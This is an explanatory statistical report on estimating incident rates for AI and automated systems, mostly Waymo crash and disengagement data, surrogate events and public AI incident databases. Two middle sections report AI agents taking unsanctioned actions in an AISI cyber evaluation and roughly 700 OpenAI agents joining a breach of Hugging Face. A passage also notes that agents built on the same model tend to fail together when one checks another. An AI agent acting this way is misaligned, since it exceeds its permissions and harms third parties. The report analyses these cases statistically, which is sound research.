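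If a company has counts for all 24 months, chance alone would usually keep φ between roughly 0.5 and 1.7. The values for Waymo and Pony AI are above that range, while those for Cruise and Zoox are well within it.

Waymo's slope corresponds to a fall of about 40% over two years. With the ordinary Poisson standard error of 0.011, the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Pan and colleagues call this weakly negative. With the quasi-Poisson standard error of 0.016, the slope is only 1.3 standard errors below zero, too close to distinguish from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction.

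The corrected interval runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise over the two years, so Waymo's cars may still have improved. Pan and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the Waymo programme should keep monitoring and not report progress yet.

They also point out that the correction does not explain the extra variation. Changes in the fleet or its routes could have caused it, or some months may have had clusters of events. A negative binomial model might then be more suitable, or generalised estimating equations, which allow for correlation between counts from the same group. They add that Zoox drove too little to give a reliable slope. Whether fewer disengagements would mean fewer crashes is a separate question.

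### What the records of individual cars add

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, had already studied the same disengagements car by car. They used a recurrent-event model, which describes when events happen to something that can have more than one. For car *i* on day *t*, the expected rate of disengagements is:

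λᵢ(t) = uᵢ × λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

The car's mileage that day is xᵢ(t), estimated from monthly figures. The company's rate per thousand miles, λ₀(t), may change from day to day but is the same for all its cars. The last factor, uᵢ, lets some cars have more disengagements per mile than others. It follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1, so a car's total count follows a negative binomial distribution.

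Hong and colleagues tried four shapes for λ₀(t). Three were standard curves from software testing, each with two or three coefficients. The fourth was a spline, a flexible curve made of several joined pieces. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra coefficient, so a lower value is better.

| Company | φ in the monthly analysis | Variance between cars | AIC advantage of the spline over the best standard curve |
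|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | 0.0001 | 13.5 |
| Cruise | 1.09 | 0.0000 | 1.3 |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | 0.0000 | 19.0 |
| Zoox | 1.12 | 0.0197 | −1.1 |

They found almost no variation between cars at any of the companies. This is compatible with the overdispersion at Waymo and Pony AI, which is variation between months. Differences between cars largely average out in a company's monthly total if the same cars drive similar shares of the miles each month. A poor software release or a move to harder streets doesn't average out, because it affects the whole fleet at once. Waymo's monthly rate would only need to vary by about a third around its trend to produce a φ of 2.

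The spline results fit this explanation. The flexible curve was clearly better only for Waymo and Pony AI, the two companies with overdispersed monthly counts, which suggests that their rates rose and fell in ways that a simple trend misses. The data did not include the test environment or the vehicle model, so Hong and colleagues could not look for the reasons.

They also reached a more favourable conclusion about Waymo, whose disengagement rate they describe as falling from near 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles. But the coefficients of their best standard curve for Waymo imply a rate that rises from about 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months and then falls to 0.056. A single monthly slope averages the rise and the fall, which partly explains why the slope in the later analysis is so small.

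The shape of the curve can also favour a finding of improvement. One of the standard curves, the Musa-Okumoto model, has the form:

λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

Neither coefficient can be negative, so the rate can fall or stay level but cannot rise. This curve had the lowest AIC for Zoox, with θ₁ estimated at zero and a constant rate of 0.59 per thousand miles. An analyst using only this model could not have discovered that Zoox was getting worse.

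Pony AI's improvement looks less certain in the car-level records than in the monthly analysis. In the first 200 days, all the company's disengagements came from two cars with low mileage. The estimated rate fell from about 10 per thousand miles to about 0.1, but the high initial rate could reflect the early software, those two cars or the places where they drove. Multiplying a standard error by √φ cannot account for this, because the monthly totals do not show how many cars were involved.

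To measure uncertainty, Hong and colleagues refitted the spline many times, giving each car a new random weight each time. Pony AI's estimates varied widely because they depended heavily on the weights of two of its cars. In simulations, the resulting 95% bands included the true curve less than 95% of the time when there were few cars, and close to 95% of the time only when there were more than 200. Pony AI had 23 cars and Zoox had 32. Reweighting cars also doesn't show how the results might have differed if the whole fleet had driven in other conditions.

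### When one failure triggers another

The models above allow the rate to vary, but a disengagement does not make the next one more likely. A triggering model adds this possibility. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Fenglian Pan and other researchers, who simulated the perception system of an automated car. They introduced errors into three modules, two that detect objects and one that estimates the car's position, and modelled the error rate of each module *m* as:

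λₘ(t) = own error rate + Σ (extra error rate caused by past errors in each other module)

Models that treated the modules as independent fitted worse. The researchers had introduced the original errors themselves, so they knew where the errors began. Records from real use rarely include this, and two errors that occur close together may share a cause without either triggering the other.

Dependence also undermines a common argument for adding a second agent to check the first. If each agent misses one in 1,000 dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same action only one time in a million. But if they always miss the same actions, the second agent adds nothing. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

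### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Clustering also appeared in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in July 2026. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents cause harm, but they can still show whether the actions were independent.

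The runs averaged 19/122, or 0.156, actions each. If every run had this same rate, a Poisson model would give each one a probability of 1 − exp(−0.156), or 14.4%, of at least one action. We would then expect about 17.6 of the 122 runs to have an action, compared with the 10 that AISI found.

Some of this gap arises because the total combines seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The table shows the same calculation with a separate rate for each model.

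| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Runs expected to have an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 10 | 16.0 |

Giving each model its own rate lowers the expected number only from 17.6 to 16.0, so differences between models explain little of the clustering. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread at random across its 43 runs, the chance of them all falling in nine or fewer runs would be less than 1 in 1,000.

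The report does not list how many actions each run contained, but the totals put φ for Mythos 5 alone between 1.6 (if the actions were spread as evenly as possible over the nine runs) and 5.0 (if one run contained nine of them). The true value is probably towards the upper end, because AISI writes that most of the 19 cases came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

A logistic model of runs would avoid the problem of several actions in one run. Mythos 5 took at least one unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. But AISI found that later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in a number of runs, which may be a shared cause of the unsanctioned actions. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty.

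The five models with no recorded actions averaged only about nine runs each. A model that took such actions in 21% of its runs would still have a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs, so there are too few runs to show that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5.

### One event or 700?

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. An analyst could count this as one event or as 700. The figures come from *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, a TechCentral.ie news report on an investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

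If the agents had acted independently, the share that took part would be 58%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%. That would be a very precise estimate of how often such agents join an attack. But these agents were in contact with one another, so their choices were not 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent observations in a group of *n*:

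effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two members of the group. For 1,200 agents, the effective number is about 92 when ρ is only 0.01, and about two when ρ is 0.5.

Counting the breach as one event gives a much less precise estimate. With one breach in one round of testing, the 95% interval for the expected number of breaches in a similar round is about 0.03 to 5.6. This wider interval better reflects how little we can learn about the next round from a single breach.

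The best unit to count depends on the decision. Hugging Face would want to know how often breaches happen, so it should count this breach as one event. A team that has to review every agent's conduct needs to count all 700 agents involved. Recording one event with a size of 700 agents serves both purposes. Analysts can then model the frequency and size of events separately, and multiply the expected number of events by their average size to forecast how many agents will be involved.

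When failures cluster by scenario, exposure has to be counted in scenarios too. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It has since fixed the scenario responsible, so that rate is a poor forecast for the next 10,000 simulations. Future risk depends more on how often a new scenario contains a similar fault. To estimate that, an analyst would need to know how many scenarios Irregular has built and how many were faulty.

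## How can thin records be strengthened with data from elsewhere?

An operator with few incidents can use two other kinds of data. The first is the same system's record in other places, which an analyst can combine with the local record through partial pooling. This assumes that the places resemble one another. The second is a count of surrogate events, which are less harmful than the incidents but far more frequent. Surrogates are useful only if their ratio to incidents stays the same. The most detailed public tests of both assumptions come from road traffic.

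### Partial pooling

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has had seven crashes in a new city. An analyst who uses only those seven crashes will get a very uncertain crash rate. The average rate across all the fleet's cities draws on many more crashes, but this city may really differ from the others. Partial pooling combines the two:

pooled rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1. Actuaries often calculate it with the Bühlmann–Straub formula, which dates from 1970:

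Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the local exposure in miles, and K is the variance of a city's rate from one period to another divided by the variance in rates between cities. The local record therefore gets more weight when the city has more miles, its rate is steadier and cities differ more. The local record and the average count equally when m equals K.

Jang applied the formula to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million driverless miles. The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

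| City | Million miles | Crashes | Weight | Crashes per million miles | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 7.29 | 74 | 0.115 | 10.15 | 6.12 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 186 | 0.315 | 7.23 | 6.11 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 254 | 0.394 | 6.98 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 134 | 0.455 | 2.90 | 4.37 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. For San Francisco, the calculation is:

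1. Z = 36.37 / (36.37 + 56) = 0.394
2. Pooled rate = 0.394 × 6.98 + 0.606 × 5.59 = 6.14

Austin had the highest rate but the fewest miles, so its pooled rate ends up close to the average.

The weights are surprisingly low for cities with 74 to 254 crashes. If crashes within each city showed only Poisson variation, the standard formulas would give a K of about 0.7 million miles and a weight of 0.98 for San Francisco. Jang measured how much the rate varied between software versions and quarters within each city, and the published weights imply about 25 times the Poisson variation. Changes in software or routes could explain some of the excess, but so could errors in dividing up the miles, since the public data do not give mileage by software version.

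### Adding software versions and local conditions

Jang's main model is a hierarchical Poisson regression:

log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆ + α + γ + δ

The term α is the effect of the city, γ is the effect of the software version, and δ allows a version to do better or worse in a particular city. The six covariates are the share of intersections with signals and the five conditions listed earlier, such as intersection density and driving in rain.

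The model is hierarchical because it treats the city effects as draws from a common distribution, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and estimates τ along with everything else. If τ is small, the model pulls every city close to the average. If τ is large, each city keeps roughly its own rate. The model treats version effects in the same way. For a simplified model with only city effects, Jang derives an approximate weight:

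Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

N is the number of crashes in the city. With Jang's estimate of 0.38 for τ, a city with seven crashes gets a weight of one half, and San Francisco, with 254, gets 0.97. The 0.97 is far above the 0.394 from the Bühlmann–Straub formula because the simplified model assumes Poisson variation within a city. The two methods imply different amounts of noise, and an insurer would have to decide which amount is more realistic before using either weight.

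None of the six covariates has a clear effect, since every coefficient is within 1.6 standard deviations of zero. Jang gave each coefficient a standard deviation of 0.5 before using any crash data, and the 648 crashes reduced this only to between 0.34 and 0.47. The crashes therefore added little information about these conditions, which is unsurprising because features such as intersection density differ mainly between cities, and there were only four cities.

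### Predicting a city left out of the data

To test the models, Jang left out one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three and calculated the probability it gave to the actual number of crashes in the omitted city. Each model's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Phoenix | All four cities |
|---|---|---|
| One common rate | −86.94 | −133.16 |
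| Partial pooling, unrelated city effects | −5.78 | −28.19 |
| Partial pooling, similarity in recorded conditions | −5.88 | −30.23 |
| Partial pooling, similarity in human crash rates | −5.87 | −29.57 |
| Partial pooling, learned similarity | −5.95 | −30.17 |

Jang concludes that partial pooling "decisively outperforms no pooling", but the comparison was with a common rate for all cities, which is complete pooling. Phoenix accounts for about two-thirds of the common rate's poor score. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles, so a common rate predicted about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134. Such a gap is almost impossible under a Poisson model with a single rate, whereas partial pooling predicts a wider range of counts because it allows for differences between cities.

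A score of −28.19 is still not good. A forecast that gave equal probability to every count from 0 to 1,000 in each city would have scored −27.6, and one that used a range of 0 to 2,000 would have scored −30.4. Partial pooling avoided the common rate's overconfidence, but this test gives no evidence that it could predict a new city's crashes with useful precision.

The learned similarity was meant to improve on this by giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small cells and described each by its roads, population, land use and past crashes. Jang then trained a neural network to place cells with similar human crash rates close together, and compared cities by the average position of their cells. The model assumes that similar cities have similar values of α.

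By this measure, Austin and Phoenix are the most alike of the four cities, with a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, yet they had the highest and lowest crash rates in Jang's data. As expected, the learned similarity did worst on Austin, scoring −9.84 compared with −8.16 for unrelated city effects.

Jang argues that four cities are too few for a fair test, and supports this with simulations in which the learned similarity was correct by design. About a quarter of the simulated four-city tests still showed no advantage over treating city effects as unrelated. With 40 crashes per city, a test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over the simpler similarity in recorded conditions. Because the simulations assume that the learned similarity is correct, they can estimate how much data a test would need but are not evidence for that assumption.

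### How errors in mileage change the result

Jang had no mileage for the exact period or for each city within it. The total of 116 million miles is an interpolation between two published milestones, and Jang divided it among the cities according to their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. Phoenix, where the service began, has a larger share of those cumulative miles than of recent driving.

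Waymo's safety pages provide figures for checking the shares. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports a cumulative total of 127 million miles as of September 2025. Waymo broke this total down by city and published the same breakdown for March 2026. Subtracting the September figures from the March figures gives the miles driven in each city during those six months. The last column below divides Jang's 116 million miles according to each city's share of the miles driven in that period.

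| City | Share of miles in Jang's study | Share, October 2025 to March 2026 | Crash rate in Jang's study | Crash rate with recent shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 31% | 32% | 6.98 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 40% | 27% | 2.90 | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 22% | 30% | 7.23 | 5.4 |
| Austin | 6% | 11% | 10.15 | 5.9 |

Austin's rate falls by about 40% and is no longer the highest. The true rates probably lie between the two columns, because the recent shares cover only six months of the period and Phoenix's share was larger before that.

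Much of partial pooling's advantage also depends on the original shares. With the recent shares, a common rate would have scored about −35 instead of −133 in the test above. Most of the apparent differences between cities may have been errors in exposure.

The total mileage may also be too low. Waymo's figures show about 88 million miles in the four cities from October to March, which leaves only 28 million for the other five months, June to September and April. That seems too few, because Waymo drove about 44 million miles in those cities in just the last three months of 2025. A higher total would reduce every crash rate by the same proportion.

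### Why the forecasts for new cities are too low

Jang's median forecasts were 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, 0.68 for Miami and 0.98 for Denver. The lowest observed rate in any city was 2.90, or about 4.2 with the recent mileage shares, so errors in mileage cannot explain the gap.

The software version, mentioned earlier as a likely reason, can. Jang's formula for a new city is:

rate = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆ + α)

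The medians for Miami, Denver and Boston leave out γ, which is the same as assuming a version with average risk. The estimate of β₀ is 0.02, so with the other terms at zero the rate is exp(0.02), or 1.02. The version involved in about 99% of the recorded crashes has a γ of 1.81. Adding it raises the rate to exp(1.83), or 6.2, close to the overall observed rate of 5.59. Multiplying the three medians by exp(1.81), or about 6.1, gives 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, all within the range of the observed rates.

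These corrected figures are approximate, because β₀ and γ are both uncertain and their errors tend to offset each other. If an insurer expected Denver to get a new version whose risk was unknown, it would have to add the uncertainty about γ instead. That would leave the median near 1 but widen the 95% interval from 0.2–3.9 to roughly 0.1–12. The published forecasts fit neither this case nor the one that the corrected figures describe.

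The version effect may not be real. The dominant version's estimated crash rate is about 14 to 16 times that of the other two, which had only about six crashes between them. Jang does not say how the miles were divided among versions. If the other two were assigned too many miles, their crash rates would look far too low.

Jang also shows how the forecasts would change after the first million miles. Denver's median would move from 0.98 to 0.65 if there were no crashes, 0.96 if there were one, and 1.76 if there were three. But at the overall observed rate, the fleet would have five or six crashes in its first million miles, while an insurer that relied on the published median would have budgeted for one. The fleet would have three or fewer only about one time in five.

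Some conditions are missing from the record altogether. Waymo notes that the cities where it operated had no appreciable snowfall. Pooling data from those cities therefore cannot show how the cars would perform in a Denver or Boston winter.

### Which crashes to pool

The count of 648 crashes also depends on an unusual reporting rule. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had to report a crash without injuries if it caused more than $1,000 of damage (Waymo, 2025). Below that amount, they must report it only if it involved a single vehicle or if the automated vehicle struck something. A minor crash can therefore go unreported if another driver hits a robotaxi, but not if the robotaxi hits another car. Waymo stopped comparing its total with human crash rates because no records of human drivers' crashes follow this rule.

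The table gives Waymo's crash rate under six definitions. The first and fourth rows come from Jang, who takes the insurance claims from an earlier study. The second comes from IIHS, and the others come from Waymo and run through June 2026.

| What counts | Million miles | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reportable crash | 116 | 5.59 | No comparable figure |
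| Crash a person would report to the police | 50 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 271.3 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Liability claim | 25.3 | 0.43 | 88% lower for damage, 92% for injury |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 271.3 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 271.3 | 0.01 | 95% lower |

The rate for reportable crashes is about 13 times the rate for claims, so Jang warns insurers to replace the crash counts with their own claims before setting a price.

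The injury comparison is the best supported. IIHS, which does not rely on Waymo to decide which crashes count, found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises work by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer over 7.1 million miles.

Results for single cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. But in Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The human data may explain part of this difference. According to Waymo's release notes, California's police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage, and missing human crashes would make the automated cars look worse by comparison.

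Waymo publishes injury rates and mileage by city, so we can apply the Bühlmann–Straub formula without interpolating mileage. We derived the crash counts below from the published rates and calculated the weights assuming Poisson variation within each city.

| City | Injury crashes | Million miles | Rate per million miles | Weight | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 58 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
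| Atlanta | 7 | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 55 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Phoenix | 52 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Austin | 11 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

K is large here, about 89 million miles, because the cities hardly differ. If all five had the same true rate, chance would produce differences this large about one time in five. Atlanta's seven crashes therefore get little weight. For a sixth city, the formula gives a rate of 0.67, with a range of about 0.5 to 0.85.

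That range is probably too narrow. Five cities give only a rough idea of how much cities differ. Companies also choose where to launch, so the next city may be harder than the earlier ones.

### What makes a surrogate event useful

Partial pooling still needs incidents somewhere, so when there are very few anywhere, surrogate events offer another way to measure risk. A common example in road safety is a near miss with a short time-to-collision, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. According to *HERMES* (2026), near misses are counted because their causes are related to those of crashes and they are far more common.

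Suppose the company with ten incidents in 250,000 tasks also recorded 1,000 near misses, such as destructive commands that a user cancelled in time. There were 100 near misses per incident. If this ratio is stable, then:

incident rate = near-miss rate / 100

The margin of error is about 6% for the near-miss rate and 62% for the incident rate. But the company estimated the ratio of 100 near misses per incident from the same ten incidents, so its estimate of the absolute risk is no more precise than before.

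Near-miss data help when the company compares two conditions, such as the system before and after an update. If the update halved the near-miss rate, the company would know within weeks and could infer that the incident rate had also halved. To detect the same change from incidents alone, it would need more than a million tasks with each version.

That inference fails if the update changes the ratio. The new version might ask users for confirmation more clearly, which would prevent the mistakes users were already catching but not the others. Near misses would fall by half while incidents stayed the same, so the ratio would drop from 100 to 50. The company would not notice until it had counted enough incidents.

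Li and colleagues cite two principles for judging whether a surrogate is valid. Its causes should resemble those of the harm, and the frequencies of the two events should be strongly correlated. Estimating absolute risk also requires a stable ratio between those frequencies, which neither principle guarantees. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about near misses on roads. Many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation with crashes varies with the setting and the chosen threshold. The paper describes these measures as reliable for ranking relative severity but not for quantifying absolute risk.

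Even mild crashes can be poor surrogates for severe ones. Waymo's human benchmark has 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 injury crashes, or 5.7%. Applying this ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious ones, roughly three times the three recorded. The count of three could rise slightly, because Waymo leaves a case out while it waits for the police report.

### Hard braking and crashes

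In January 2026, Li and colleagues published a large test of one surrogate, hard braking by ordinary vehicles. They used data from cars running Google's Android Auto during navigation, and counted an event whenever a car slowed more sharply than a set threshold. They compared these events with about ten years of police-reported crashes on roughly 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The records contained about 1.3 million crashes in California and 430,000 in Virginia. About 18 times as many segments had hard-braking events as had reported crashes.

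The crash counts were overdispersed, so Li and colleagues used a negative binomial model with the logarithm of the hard-braking rate as a covariate. They also adjusted for road type, lanes, ramps and curves. The coefficient for hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia (standard error 0.02) and 0.02 in California (standard error 0.007). Both coefficients are statistically distinguishable from zero, and Li and colleagues conclude that hard braking is a reliable proxy for crash risk.

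If the ratio of crashes to hard braking were stable, doubling the hard-braking rate would double the crash rate, and the coefficient would be about 1. In Virginia, doubling the hard-braking rate was associated with a crash rate only 17% higher, and in California the increase was 1.4%. One California freeway segment, where two busy ramps meet, had more than 70 times the state's average freeway rate of hard braking. Based on the California coefficient, its crash rate would be 9% higher than that of a similar segment with average hard braking.

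The average rates for each type of road also show that the ratio of hard braking to crashes varies. The table lists the published hard-braking rate divided by the crash rate. These ratios are rough because most of the hard-braking rates have only one significant digit.

| Road type | Hard-braking events per crash, California | Hard-braking events per crash, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 4,000 | 2,900 |
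| Arterial roads | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| Highways without controlled access | 3,200 | 310 |
| Highways with controlled access | 590 | 1,400 |

The figure of 310 may come from a misprint, because Virginia's hard-braking rate on those highways is a tenth of California's, yet the two states' crash rates are nearly equal. Without that figure, the ratio still varies about sevenfold.

The relationship between hard braking and crashes may be stronger than the coefficients indicate. The braking data cover one recent month while the crash data cover years, and random variation in such a short sample pushes a coefficient towards zero. Adjusting for road type also removes the part of the relationship that exists because some types of road are more dangerous than others. A highway agency could still use hard braking to decide which roads to inspect first, because that requires only a ranking.

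The study covered road traffic in general and did not examine automated vehicles, whose crashes have a different mix of causes. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those in the human benchmark. A ratio between sharp braking and crashes that was measured in human traffic would therefore probably be wrong for a robotaxi fleet. An automated car might also brake sharply more often simply because its developers made it cautious.

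### Why disengagements are a doubtful surrogate

Disengagements are the best-known surrogate for crashes in automated vehicles, and they are the measure of reliability in the monthly trends described earlier. Many happen because a test driver decides to take over, so their number depends on the driver's caution and the company's instructions as well as on the software. A company that tells its drivers to intervene early will record more disengagements and may have fewer crashes.

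Taking over also removes the evidence needed to estimate the ratio. If a driver brakes before the car reaches an intersection, nobody can observe whether the car would have stopped by itself. A company can simulate what would have happened, but the estimate then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) nevertheless converts disengagements into accidents. It uses a rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles for Waymo to infer a potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This in effect assumes that between 1 in 12 and 1 in 50 disengagements would have ended in an accident. The inferred accident range happens to include the observed rates for police-reportable crashes (one per 780,000 miles) and injury crashes (one per 1.5 million miles), but it excludes the rate for all reportable crashes in Jang's data (one per 180,000 miles). The paper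 does not specify which kind of accident it means.

The conversion also takes a ratio from supervised test cars and applies it to driverless ones. A driverless car has no one at the wheel to take over, so some situations that would have ended in a disengagement during testing may end in a crash.

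## Can public incident databases supply the data?

Public databases contain thousands of accounts of harm from AI systems, but they can't supply incident rates on their own. They don't record how much people used the systems, and nobody knows what share of incidents they miss. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with estimates, some of which are too rough to show whether a risk is rising or falling.

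### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The expected number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = incident rate × exposure × reporting probability

Suppose a chatbot causes two incidents per million conversations, people hold 100 million conversations a year, and the reporting probability, the chance that an incident reaches the database, is 5%. We would expect ten reports a year. The next year there are 20 reports, and the table shows four possible explanations for the increase.

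| Invented example | Incidents per million conversations | Conversations (millions) | Reporting probability | Expected reports | Actual incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 100 | 5% | 10 | 200 |
| The chatbot became more dangerous | 4 | 100 | 5% | 20 | 400 |
| People used it more | 2 | 200 | 5% | 20 | 400 |
| Journalists paid more attention | 2 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 200 |
| It became safer, but use and attention doubled | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 200 |

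Regression can't separate these explanations if a covariate affects both harm and reporting. Suppose a database has four times as many reports per conversation for teenagers as for adults. A Poisson model with conversations as the offset would estimate a rate ratio of 4, but what it has estimated is a product:

ratio of reports = ratio of incident rates × ratio of reporting probabilities

If a database contains four times as many reports per teenage user as per adult user, teenagers might suffer harm twice as often and have it reported twice as often, or they might suffer harm at the same rate as adults and have it reported four times as often. Collecting more reports would only give a more precise estimate of the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate, without separating the two.

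The reporting probability cancels out of a comparison between two groups if it is the same in both. This could be roughly true of two versions of one product that people use in the same month, but it is less likely for two years or two kinds of victim.

Estimated reporting rates vary widely across other fields. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft entered the US aviation regulator's records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The true number of cases would be about 1.1 times the number of reports at the first rate and about 21 times at the second.

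Analysts can sometimes estimate the reporting probability by comparing two lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 are on both. The second list then contains half of the incidents on the first. If the lists are independent, it also contains about half of all incidents, so the total is about 100. But the two main AI databases both rely on news coverage, so they tend to include the same widely covered incidents and miss the same unnoticed ones. This method would therefore overestimate the share of incidents they contain.

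### How the two main databases collect cases

Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles, and editors group articles about the same event. The database's definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near harms. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions. The database's incident counts therefore depend partly on what a small group of people happen to read.

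The editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software.

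The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a more automated system. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works as follows:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
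3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become separate entries, so coverage of a lawsuit or an anniversary can add to the count without any new harm. By 2026 the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database.

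Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching US entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one distinct case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem, because a single entry could represent thousands of people. It had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. A model of the number of harms would depend almost entirely on these two entries, although a model of the number of entries would treat them like any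 others.

Recent months also appear safer than they were, because some incidents are reported late. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, but a median delay of only one day for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) since 2021. To correct for late reports, they multiplied the newest month's deepfake count by up to five, so one more report in that month could add five incidents to the corrected series.

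### Media reports compared with mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues compared monthly vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 with California's mandatory collision reports, a more complete record. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

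They also used each record to assign every month to one of six phases, adapted from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and a month's phase depends on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The phases from the two records matched in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

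Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase, and California never had a month in that phase. The two agreed on the phase in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The correlation was also bound to be low because the database has so few incidents. California received roughly ten collision reports a month. If the monthly count had a standard deviation of five, and the database had recorded a random 6% of the same collisions, the correlation would still have been only about 0.4. The database also includes events that would not appear in the state's collision reports, such as incidents outside California and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

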